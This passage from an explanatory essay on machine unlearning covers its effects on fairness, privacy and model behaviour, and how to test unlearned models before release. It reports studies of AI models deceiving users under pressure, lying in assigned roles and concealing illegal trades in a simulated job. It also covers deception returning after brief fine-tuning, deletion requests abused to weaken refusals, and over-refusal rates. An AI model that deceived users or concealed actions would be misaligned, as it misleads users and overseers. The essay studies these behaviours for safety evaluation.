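The same study reports that exact methods generally left more bias than approximate ones, and attributes this to how aggressively they remove data. On Pokec-n, after the 20% deletion, the average gap was 36.8 points for GEraser, a shard-based method, and 23.3 for GIF, an approximate one. But the gap for plain retraining was 31.5, so GIF was fairer because it failed to match the retrained model. A lender could not rely on that error to keep its model fair, because it might make the model less fair after the next set of deletions.

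### Language and image models

For language models, research has examined whether unlearning works equally well for everyone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, using emails from the former energy company Enron, among other data. In these emails, the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and 484, for Allentown, appears once. The researchers trained one model on a set of emails with their real area codes and another on copies in which the rarest code replaced the real one. They then unlearned those emails from both models and ran a membership inference attack, which is used to guess whether a given text was in the training data.

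The attack's score, called AUC, is the probability that it ranks a forgotten email above one the model never saw, so 0.5 means guessing. Wei and colleagues define leakage as

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

If the AUC is 0.6 for the unlearned model and 0.5 for the retrained one, the leakage is 0.2. Across six unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two language models, leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare data in most cases. The two versions of each email differed only in the area code, so the code's rarity probably caused the higher leakage.

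"Minority" here means any under-represented data, and the study doesn't measure whether the models treat groups of people equally. But it suggests that people with unusual records may get less protection from the same deletion request, and a test that deletes records at random would rarely include such records.

An image experiment in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) is less relevant to group fairness than it sounds. The experiment used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, to sort photographs of faces into young women, young men, old women and old men, and then made it forget young women. The simplest of the three methods blanked out the description "a photo of a young woman", after which the model tended to classify young women as old. The share of old women it classified correctly rose from about 26% to 97%, because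 it could no longer label them as young women.

Haruna and colleagues call this a redistribution of bias, but their fairness gap widened from 73 to 97 points mostly because the model could no longer give the right answer for any young woman. The experiment also provides little evidence about erasing individuals' data. The researchers removed a category, whereas a person who invokes Article 17 wants their own photographs removed. They deleted no training data and had no retrained model for comparison. The experiment is still a useful warning against deleting a demographic category from a classifier to make it neutral.

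### Those who leave and those who remain

In the lending example, the lender rejects ten qualified people in group B because other members of the group had their data deleted. The people rejected may never find out why. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* proves that, for some tasks, deletions can also expose the private data of people who did not have theirs deleted.

Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions for purposes such as free expression, public health and legal claims, but none that lets a lender refuse or delay deletions from a small group to keep its model fair to others. There is also a good moral case against allowing this. It would make withdrawing data hardest for members of minorities, because the lender has collected so little from people like them. The lender owes fair treatment to the people who remain, but that doesn't entitle them to someone else's records.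 Since the lender chose to use the model, it should bear the cost of correcting it.

That cost is partly financial. Suppose the lender lowers the score that applicants from B need, which restores the ten good loans but also lets in five borrowers who will default. If each default loses as much as five good loans earn, the lender gives up the profit from 25 good loans to regain the profit from 10. Using different cut-offs for different groups may also be unlawful in some countries. Oesterling and colleagues add that such adjustments are calculated from people's data, so the lender may have to redo them after each deletion.

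A correction can also narrow the gap by making group A worse off. Rejecting another 90 of A's 900 qualified applicants would lower its approval rate to 70% and bring the gap back to four points, without helping anyone in B. The penalty that Oesterling and colleagues use depends only on the difference between the groups, so it does not rule this out. After each correction, the lender should therefore compare each group's approval rate with its rate before the deletions.

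Checking fairness requires data about group membership, and deletions reduce that data too. The GDPR gives data about race special protection, so a lender may have few lawful ways to collect it. If people who ask for erasure are also removed from the test set, the number of qualified applicants from B might fall from 100 to 40, and the margin of error on B's approval rate would grow from about 8 points to 13. A lender that expects many deletions should recruit a separate test group that agrees to this use of its data, and replace members as they leave.

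## Removing deception and checking whether a removal lasts

Unlearning can make a model less honest or less fair, but developers can also use it to remove dishonest or unfair behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever a user believes or assuming that every nurse is a woman. The removal also has to last when people fine-tune the released model, compress it or hold long conversations with it, and when new deletion requests arrive.

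### Separating deception from its subject

A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights correctly answers "Darwin" when asked plainly which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942. But if the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) are to keep the user happy, and the user suggests Sydney, the model replies that the user is right. Making the model forget Darwin wouldn't help, because it needs that fact to answer honestly.

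Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, try to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer. They call an answer deceptive when the model asserts something it doesn't believe. To build a forget set, they ask the model the same question with and without pressure, and keep the pair only if the model answers correctly without pressure and affirms the user's false claim under it. Both answers concern the same fact, so the context distinguishes them.

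Most pairs involved flattery of this kind. The rest came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, for instance by casting the model as a spokesperson for a drug company accused of misleading doctors. Tang and Khanna collected 1,359 pairs from the DeepSeek model (R1 below) and 2,760 from QwQ-32B, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used 500 pairs per model for training.

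They compared several ways of using the pairs. NPO makes the deceptive answer less probable. Another method, which they call counterfactual distillation, trains the model to give its neutral answer under pressure. If $c^+$ is the pressured context, and $t_H$ and $y_H$ are the reasoning and answer the model gave without pressure, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} = -\log \pi_\theta(t_H, y_H \mid x, c^+).$$

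Their own method, PACT, uses the same answers but adds a short passage to the start of the reasoning, in which the model writes that it has been told to agree but will answer on the merits. PACT also has a retain set of harmless system-prompt tasks, such as following a format, playing a character or keeping a secret.

### How much deception went, and what went with it

Another language model judged whether the models' answers were deceptive when they faced new questions under pressure. The table gives the share of answers it judged deceptive, how often the models followed harmless system-prompt instructions, and how many of 30 secrets they kept.

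| Method | R1: deceptive | R1: instructions followed | R1: secrets kept | QwQ: deceptive | QwQ: instructions followed | QwQ: secrets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 82.4% | 28 | 66.6% | 94.2% | 27 |
| NPO | 25.0% | 82.6% | 25 | 2.5% | 96.6% | 18 |
| Copying neutral answers | 2.5% | 54.8% | 2 | 0.7% | 74.8% | 2 |
| PACT | 2.5% | 81.4% | 25 | 1.0% | 93.6% | 28 |

NPO, which penalises one answer without specifying a better one, helped QwQ less than its result suggests. The model mostly stopped affirming the false claim, but it kept flattering the user and gave the right answer only 22% of the time under pressure, compared with 73% without it.

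Copying the neutral answers removed the deception but taught the models to ignore their system prompts, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. For example, a model told to keep a surprise party secret might list the party as a possibility when the guest of honour asked about it. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed because those tests don't use system prompts.

PACT avoided most of this damage. With it, R1 and QwQ were as accurate under pressure as without pressure, at about 49% and 73% respectively. But it made the models less willing to accept a user's suggestion when the models didn't know the answer. On such questions, QwQ's agreement with users who were right fell from 82% to 30%, and its agreement with users who were wrong fell from 58% to 4%. That tradeoff is good for a general chatbot, but perhaps not for one whose users are experts.

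Tang and Khanna didn't measure refusals of harmful requests or fairness between groups. Each result in the table comes from one training run, and they didn't compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts.

### Whether removal can correct a model's values

Barez and colleagues argue that values emerge from all of a model's knowledge, so targeted removal alone can't reliably correct them. PACT isn't a counterexample, because it trains the model on better answers and removes no knowledge. NPO comes closest to pure removal, and it left a quarter of R1's answers deceptive. The damage from copying neutral answers spread, which also fits their view that a model's behaviours are entangled.

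The experiment does count against the stronger claim that correcting an ethically important behaviour requires rebuilding much of the model. Training on five hundred examples nearly eliminated one kind of deception, and the effect extended beyond the prompt used in training. Without the instruction to please the user, R1 gave in to users' false beliefs 16.9% of the time before training and 3.9% afterwards. Tang and Khanna ran this test on the copying method, which uses the same answers as PACT.

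If the method had corrected the models' values, they should also be more honest in other situations, such as when lying would serve an employer. But it only halved the rate at which the models lied in a role such as the drug company's spokesperson, from 44% to 21% in QwQ and from 35% to 18% in R1. In a simulated trading job where the models could profit from inside information, it reduced illegal trades, but models that did trade illegally were no less likely to conceal it. The training seems to have corrected a habit of giving in to users more than it made the models honest in general.

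### Unlearning social bias

With stereotypes, the developer doesn't want the model to forget the word "nurse", only to stop associating it with women. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, therefore aim to make a neutral word $w$ equally probable whichever group, $G_i$ or $G_j$, an otherwise identical context $x$ mentions:

$$p(w \mid x, G_i) = p(w \mid x, G_j).$$

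Liu and colleagues' method, BiasUnlearn, applies NPO to stereotyped sentences and ordinary training to versions that contradict the stereotype. A KL penalty on unrelated text protects the model's general ability. NPO and the ordinary training push the model in the same direction, so it can overshoot and become biased the other way. To prevent this, they mix some of the contradicting sentences into the forget set. They also swap the forget and retain sets for any category of bias where the model overshoots.

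They trained on StereoSet, a collection of sentences that each have a version expressing a stereotype and a version contradicting it. They tested on other StereoSet examples and on CrowS-Pairs, a separate collection. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50 is ideal.

| Test | Llama3-8B: before | Llama3-8B: after | Mistral-7B: before | Mistral-7B: after |
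|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, overall | 67.7 | 51.7 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 60.3 | 49.6 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 59.1 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 47.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 74.3 | 52.4 | 69.5 | 51.4 |

The models' ability to prefer meaningful sentences to irrelevant ones fell by only 0.4 points in Llama and 1.4 in Mistral.

The forgetting step in BiasUnlearn seems to help. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral only on sentences that contradict stereotypes, its StereoSet score fell to 47.6, but its CrowS-Pairs score for religion rose from 69.5 to 71.4. BiasUnlearn's improvement carried over to CrowS-Pairs much better.

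A score of 50 doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model that favours stereotypes about one religion and contradicts them about another could average 50. These tests also compare the probabilities of sentences, so they don't show whether a model would recommend equally qualified applicants for a job at equal rates.

*MASCRDM* (2026) adapts BiasUnlearn to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, as a baseline. Its version aims to stop training when every category is within two points of 50 on StereoSet. A good StereoSet score is then partly a result of the stopping rule, so the developer needs a different test to find out whether the bias is gone.

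### Further training after release

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further. In Tang and Khanna's experiments, training on ten new examples of deceptive answers undid most of PACT's effect. They measured deception with an automatic text check, which gives somewhat different rates from the judge. The share of questions with a deceptive answer rose from 2.9% to between 59% and 75% in QwQ, depending on the examples, and from 6.8% to about 78% in R1. Before unlearning, the rates were 71% for QwQ and 63% for R1. Examples about questions that the unlearning had never covered worked as well as the original ones.

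To check whether ten examples would teach any model to deceive, Tang and Khanna gave them to the original models. Of the questions those models had answered honestly, QwQ began to give in on 44% and R1 on 31%, so it was easier to bring deception back than to teach it for the first time. This may be because training on neutral answers mainly shifted activity in the late layers, which a little more training could cancel. After the training on neutral answers, the models' internal activity still distinguished pressured from neutral contexts almost perfectly.

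Ordinary further training did much less harm. After 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, the deception rate of models trained by copying rose from 1.1% to 2.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 5.8% in R1. Tang and Khanna didn't repeat this test with PACT. The removal of hazardous knowledge may be less durable, since Barez and colleagues cite studies in which the knowledge returned after fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless, unrelated data.

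Tang and Khanna also tried a version of the copying method that anticipates relearning. After relearning from ten deceptive examples, the deception rate was only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in R1, but with 25 examples QwQ's rate reached 86%. This version also made context blindness worse. Under pressure, the models mentioned the user in only 7% and 4% of their reasoning, so a person monitoring that reasoning would have less to notice.

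These tests measured whether deception returned, but not how further training affected refusals or fairness. Li, Li and colleagues' relearning test provides some evidence about refusals. In that test, a model unlearned with gradient ascent lost most of its advantage over the original, so a developer who relies on such a gain should assume it's fragile.

Liu and colleagues report that weight changes learned on a base model still reduce social bias when added to an instruction-tuned version of it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether stereotypes return when someone trains the debiased model further.

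### Compression

Developers often compress a model before release by storing each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantization. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the allowed values are evenly spaced at a distance $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = w_{\min} + \Delta\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right).$$

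Suppose $w_{\min}$ is 0 and $\Delta$ is 0.01. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.023 to 0.024, both values round to 0.02, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning.

Unlearning often changes weights by far less than the gaps between the values that compression allows. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) estimate that it typically moves each weight of Llama-3.1-8B by about a millionth, while the narrowest gap is about 840 millionths. If the weights were spread evenly across such a gap, only about one in 840 would round to a different value. Those few would move by a whole gap, which may be why compression usually brings back only part of what was removed.

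Sadhu and colleagues compressed models from which gradient-based methods had removed knowledge of hazardous biology, and the models' accuracy on the subject rose again. The rise is given as up to five percentage points in the paper's abstract and six to seven in its introduction. Sadhu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zhiwei Zhang and others in which compression recovered up to 83% of the removed knowledge. The effects of methods such as NPO lasted through compression, but mostly because those methods had removed so little. At standard settings, they lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by an average of 1.6 points. At stronger settings, they removed more, but the models' general knowledge collapsed.

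Sadhu and colleagues' solution changes only the layers most responsible for the answers and enlarges each change until it crosses a rounding boundary. With this method, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell another four points after compression instead of rising.

Removals made with other recent methods also last fairly well. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting largely survived compression to eight and four bits, though the model lost some general ability at four. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit compression raised the score for knowledge of forgotten news articles by 9.4 points but lowered the score for forgotten books by 5.4.

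Compression can also damage what the model should keep. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that compression made models much less useful after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO without a retain loss.

These experiments measured knowledge and general ability but not refusals, honesty or fairness. Rounding could improve or worsen those properties. For example, compression might partly restore refusals that unlearning had weakened through very small changes, but it might also undo a developer's repair to the refusals if that repair was another small change. A developer therefore has to run the alignment tests on the compressed model that people will use.

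### Long conversations

In most tests of unlearning, the model gets each question once, but real users object and ask again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tests what happens when they do. Pan and Wang made Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology, then gave them multiple-choice questions from WMDP. In one test, they told the model when its first answer was wrong and asked for the correct one. In another, they asked the model to reconsider without saying whether it was right. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

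| Method | Llama: first answer | Llama: told it was wrong | Llama: asked to reconsider | Zephyr: first answer | Zephyr: told it was wrong | Zephyr: asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 83.0 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 81.5 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 41.5 | 24.9 | 71.6 | 28.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 25.7 | 72.0 | 48.0 | 25.5 | 70.0 | 32.7 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 25.1 |
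| RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 39.8 | 29.2 |

A model that is guessing can reach 50% if it is told when an answer is wrong and always picks a new option. It gets a quarter of the questions right at first, then a third of the remaining three quarters. Several unlearned models reached about 70% with this feedback, so they still had much of the knowledge. Llama's rise from 25% to more than 40% after a request to reconsider is particularly clear evidence of retained knowledge, because the request doesn't reveal whether the first answer was right.

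Gradient ascent and NPO had also reduced the models' MMLU scores from more than 55% to between 23% and 30%, close to guessing. The models' poor first answers on biology were therefore probably due more to a damaged ability to answer questions than to lost knowledge of biology.

RMU held up much better. Pan and Wang suspect that this is rigidity rather than forgetting, because the RMU models often repeated a wrong answer when corrected. But when another test prevented the models from choosing the same option again, the RMU models picked the right answer from the remaining three in only 35% to 37% of cases, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The other unlearned models did so in 51% to 68%. Rigidity can't explain why the RMU models scored so close to chance. The knowledge may still be in their weights, but they did not recover it in these conversations.

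RMU has a different weakness, which is that questions about the forgotten subject can impair the model's later answers on other subjects. In Pan and Wang's tests, Llama scored 55% on MMLU after RMU, but only 23% when the conversation had begun with questions from the forgotten subject. After a conversation about sociology, it scored 61%. A student who first asked about a dangerous virus might then get useless answers about history. The test questions on the forgotten subject were hazardous, so milder ones might not have this effect.

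They didn't measure refusals, honesty or fairness. Other experiments have tested honesty over several turns. Gu and colleagues' model had learned to admit ignorance, but it did this much less often after five rounds of follow-up questions. The removal of deception lasted better. QwQ trained on its neutral answers gave in 3.0% of the time over three rounds of pressure, compared with 76.6% for the original model. For R1, the figures were 10.2% and 53.8%.

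### A sequence of deletion requests

Organisations receive deletion requests one after another. Barez and colleagues point out that a developer who processes each request separately starts each round of unlearning from a model that earlier rounds have degraded. They expect the losses to accumulate until the model becomes unstable or loses much of its valuable knowledge. They offer no measurements, and their argument concerns general performance rather than refusals, honesty or fairness.

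The same could happen to refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each deletion removes 1% of whatever refusal rate remains. After $n$ deletions, the rate is

$$P_n = 90\% \times 0.99^n.$$

The first deletion lowers it to 89.1%, a change that a test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss. After 50 deletions it is about 54%. Real losses may not follow this pattern, but the example shows why a developer should compare each new version with both the original model and the previous version.

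Barez and colleagues ask whether developers should combine several requests into one round of unlearning. This would mean fewer rounds, but people would wait longer for their data to be removed. Another option is to return to the original model each time and unlearn everything requested so far. But the developer would then have to keep the original model, and usually the data too, which may defeat the purpose of the requests. Exact unlearning prevents approximation errors from building up, but fairness can still decline as more members of one group have their data removed.

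People can also make deletion requests in bad faith to weaken a model's safeguards, as Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *Refusal Is Not an Option*. A developer should therefore test whether the model still refuses harmful prompts after every batch of deletions, even those that look routine, and keep the previous version available until the new one passes.

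## Deciding whether an unlearned model can be released

Once a developer has an unlearned model, somebody has to decide whether it can replace the original. Because the side effects of unlearning are hard to predict, as Barez and colleagues argue, the tests have to cover properties that nobody expects to change. A reasonable order is:

1. Write down the properties that matter and the largest acceptable loss in each. Fix the prompts, the judge and the model's settings at the same time.
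2. Test the original model.
3. Test the unlearned model on the same prompts.
4. Give a copy of the original the same amount of training on neutral material, and test that too.
5. Train and test the retrained reference, if it is affordable.
6. Repeat the tests on the model in the form that users will get.

Whether the model can be released depends on how its deployed form compares with the original. The neutral copy and the retrained reference help the developer find the source of a loss and work out how to repair it.

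### Setting the largest acceptable loss

Statisticians call the largest acceptable loss a margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and notes that in regulatory practice for drug trials, researchers must set it before they see the data. A developer who chooses the margin afterwards can always find one that the model meets.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical limit instead of a round number. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a month. Each one-point drop in its refusal rate means 100 more harmful answers a month. If the incident team can handle 200 more, the margin is two percentage points. Over-refusal, honesty, recognition of harm and each group's approval rate need their own margins.

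### Separating unlearning from further training

Almost any further training can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions with no safety content. Both models complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than they had before. If an unlearned model refuses fewer unsafe requests than the original, the cause may therefore be the further training itself, regardless of what was in the forget set.

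The control is a copy of the original model trained for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate, layers and retain set, but with neutral text in place of the forget set. If refusals fall from 95% to 92% in the control and to 88% in the unlearned model, three of the seven points lost probably come from further training and four from the unlearning. The developer still has to count all seven against the margin, because the full drop is present in the model that users receive.

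The choice of neutral text matters. Fraser and colleagues found that a model trained on its own answers was much less harmful than one trained on people's answers to the same instructions. A control trained on the model's own answers therefore shows the effect of the training process with little new content. If even that control refuses less often after training, the developer should try fewer steps or a lower learning rate. The models that Mushtaq and colleagues fine-tuned on a compliant model's answers can't serve as neutral controls.

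Evaluators need several control runs to tell the effect of unlearning from variation between random seeds. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, the same model, data and settings gave a compliance rate of 73% or 82%, depending on the seed.

If the forget set was used only in fine-tuning, even a language model's developer can often produce the retrained reference by fine-tuning the pretrained model again without that data.

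### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in refusals from $p_1 = 95\%$ to $p_2 = 90\%$. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 430.$$

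A test with 250 harmless prompts, the number in XSTest, would detect a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 10% only about 57% of the time.

A model with a perfect test score may still give harmful answers. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 prompts is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 3%. A model that passes all 100 prompts could therefore give about 3,000 harmful answers to 100,000 similar requests. To rule out failure rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

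### Why "no significant difference" does not show preservation

Suppose the developer uses only 100 prompts per model, and refusals fall from 95 to 90. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 2, so the result is compatible with serious damage. A test this small would miss a true five-point fall almost three times out of four, and a smaller test would miss it even more often.

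This mistake occurs in recent work on unlearning. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares an unlearning method with and without an added loss on 13 measures. Every difference was within 1.2 standard errors, and the paper concludes that the model's capability was preserved. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the score fell by 3.7 points. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 7.

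A non-inferiority test assumes that the unlearned model is worse than the original by at least a set margin, unless the data rule that out. The developer calculates a confidence interval for the change and accepts the model only if the whole interval is better than the margin. For a test at the 5% level, this is usually a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on the harmful side. A small test makes the model harder to accept because it produces a wide interval.

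Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed when both models get the same ones, where $p_d$ is the share on which the models behave differently and $m$ is the margin:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}.$$

| Prompts on which the models differ | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124 | 344 | 773 |
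| 10% | 248 | 687 | 1,546 |
| 20% | 495 | 1,374 | 3,092 |

These numbers apply only if unlearning caused no loss. If the true loss is one point and the margin is two, the test has to separate values only one point apart, which takes four times as many prompts.

Singh applies the formula to tests of equivalence, which require the difference to stay within the margin in both directions. The formula then gives a power of only about 60%, because chance can push the result past either limit. If the test sets a limit only on losses, the power is the intended 80%.

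A release usually depends on tests of several properties. If five tests each have 80% power and are independent, a model that has lost nothing will pass all five only 33% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing all five, each test needs about 96% power, which takes about 80% more prompts.

A change can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, detected a difference between the languages in four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the stated margin of 10.

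Singh mainly covers compression, where two models with nearly the same average score can behave quite differently. Two compressed versions of one model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems, but 9.1% of the answers were right only in the first version and 8.5% were right only in the second. The same could happen with refusals. A model that stops refusing 30 requests about suicide methods and starts refusing 30 about song lyrics has the same refusal rate as before. The developer should therefore read the prompts on which the models differ, and set a separate margin for any subject where a single failure could be disastrous.

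### When the automatic judge is wrong

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so developers usually have another model judge them. In *SARSteer* (2025), people and a judge model labelled the same 500 answers. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 answers that people considered unsafe, but also 43 of the 314 they considered safe.

Errors like these shrink the change that a developer is trying to measure. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, then

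$$\text{measured change} = (s - f) \times \text{true change}.$$

Here $s$ is 98.4% and $f$ is 13.7%, so a true rise of 5 points in harmful answers would be measured as 4.2 points. If the margin is 4.5 points, the developer could release a model that should have failed.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models, which is doubtful when one of them produces gibberish. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. The model then answered many safety questions with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these letters unsafe. The paper recommends always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the output is according to another language model, because incoherent text usually scores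 high.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse the conclusion. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Llama model on maths problems, it gave harmful answers less often than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and more often on another.

Other judges are too lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one judge, Fanar, the ratio was about 14 to 1 in one setting. A judge may also refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude, acting as the judge, would not score two of six safety questions, whatever the tested model had answered. Developers should report such cases separately, because leaving them out removes some of the most sensitive prompts from the average.

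Refusals are also hard to count. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) rechecked 218,901 answers that a judge had labelled as refusals and found that 36.5% probably weren't. People reviewed a sample of 138 answers that the recheck had marked as mislabelled and agreed with it on 123. Some studies count refusals without a judge. In the FDCU experiments, Li and colleagues counted any output containing refusal words as a refusal, even if it went on to help.

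People should check the judge by labeling a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, its before-and-after comparison is unreliable unless corrected.

### Whether tests of forgetting measure forgetting

The developer also has to show that the unwanted knowledge is gone. Testers often try to recover it by training the model a little or searching for a prompt that brings it out. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that such tests can put knowledge into the model and then count it as knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

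Łucki and others experimented on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. After they trained it on five examples from the retain set, its accuracy on the subject rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. This is proof that the knowledge was still there only if the retain set reveals nothing about the forgotten answers.

To test that assumption, Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so couldn't have learned about its invented authors. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from a version of TOFU, then tested it on other questions, which they describe as concerning different people. Its accuracy rose significantly, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. This weakens the evidence from relearning tests that use TOFU, but it doesn't explain the earlier result on biology, which came from a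 different benchmark and only five examples.

Prompt searches may have a similar problem. The attack they studied looks for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate that recording the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits},$$

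while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. The string could therefore, in principle, contain the answers.

The string has room for the answers but may not contain them, especially since the search used fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy to search for a string. Putting this string before questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string might only have helped the original model use what it already knew, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

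Their evidence about answer formats is stronger. With an attack string, accuracy on hazardous biology was 53.9% when testers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Relearning also generally took fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. Another test measured how short a prompt could be and still produce the right answer. NPO made answers harder to obtain when the model chose a letter, but easier when it wrote them out.

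Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information as possible and match how people will use the model. In practice, testers would state how much information an attack may add and report results for several answer formats. They would also check for memorised text, which is strong evidence that unlearning failed, although its absence does not show that unlearning worked. The study covered only a few unlearning methods, and only on academic benchmarks, so it shows that these faults exist but not how common they are.

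As a control, the tester can also run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge, such as one trained on filtered data. If that model improves as much as the unlearned one, the attack probably supplied the answers.

A model can also resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures how much a model's structure has changed for the forgotten subject and for general material. After further training, models that had changed mainly on the forgotten subject gained a lot (27 points after RMU and 30 after adaptive RMU), while models that had barely changed recovered little because they had little to relearn. Low recovery is therefore a good sign only if the model did forget the subject and still works on others.

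### Testing what users will get

Feng and colleagues studied how answer format affects tests of a model's knowledge, but the format can also affect whether a model refuses a request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work in which rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions got around a model's refusals. If a product offers users fixed options, the developer should test refusals in that format.

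Feng and colleagues left the system prompt empty, but most products have one. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it separates safe requests from unsafe ones. A cautious system prompt could therefore hide a loss of refusals while also raising over-refusal. The final test should use the real system prompt, the compressed weights, and any search tools and filters. Repeating it without the filters shows how much the product depends on them.

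### Evidence from production models

No developer's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) appears to include tests of a production model's alignment before and after unlearning, though developers may run such tests privately.

The nearest case is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic says that during training it experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This raises the same question about side effects as unlearning, although unlearning removes knowledge from a finished model. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, the system card reports that the model scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on cyber tests and refused 0.28% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6.

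These figures can't isolate the effect of the attempted reduction, because the two models differ in many other ways. That would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the attempted reduction. Anthropic also compares the later Opus 4.8 with its predecessor. Customers can use such comparisons to judge whether the new model is safer overall, but not to separate out the effect of one change.

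Outside researchers can't easily test how unlearning affects a closed model. In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), the researcher Aravind Krishnan says that studies like his are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without access to models like Olmo, which Ai2 releases openly. Public evidence therefore comes mostly from open research models, and a company with a larger closed model has to produce its own evidence.

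### A release decision

Suppose a university's chatbot has unlearned hazardous biology. Before testing, the developer set a margin for each property. The changes below are in percentage points, with 90% intervals, and all the numbers are invented.

| Property | Prompts | Original | Unlearned | Change | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 1,500 | 91.0% | 95.0% | +4.0 (+2.8 to +5.2) | Fall of 2 | Pass |
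| Harmless requests refused | 1,500 | 4.0% | 9.0% | +5.0 (+3.7 to +6.3) | Rise of 3 | Fail |
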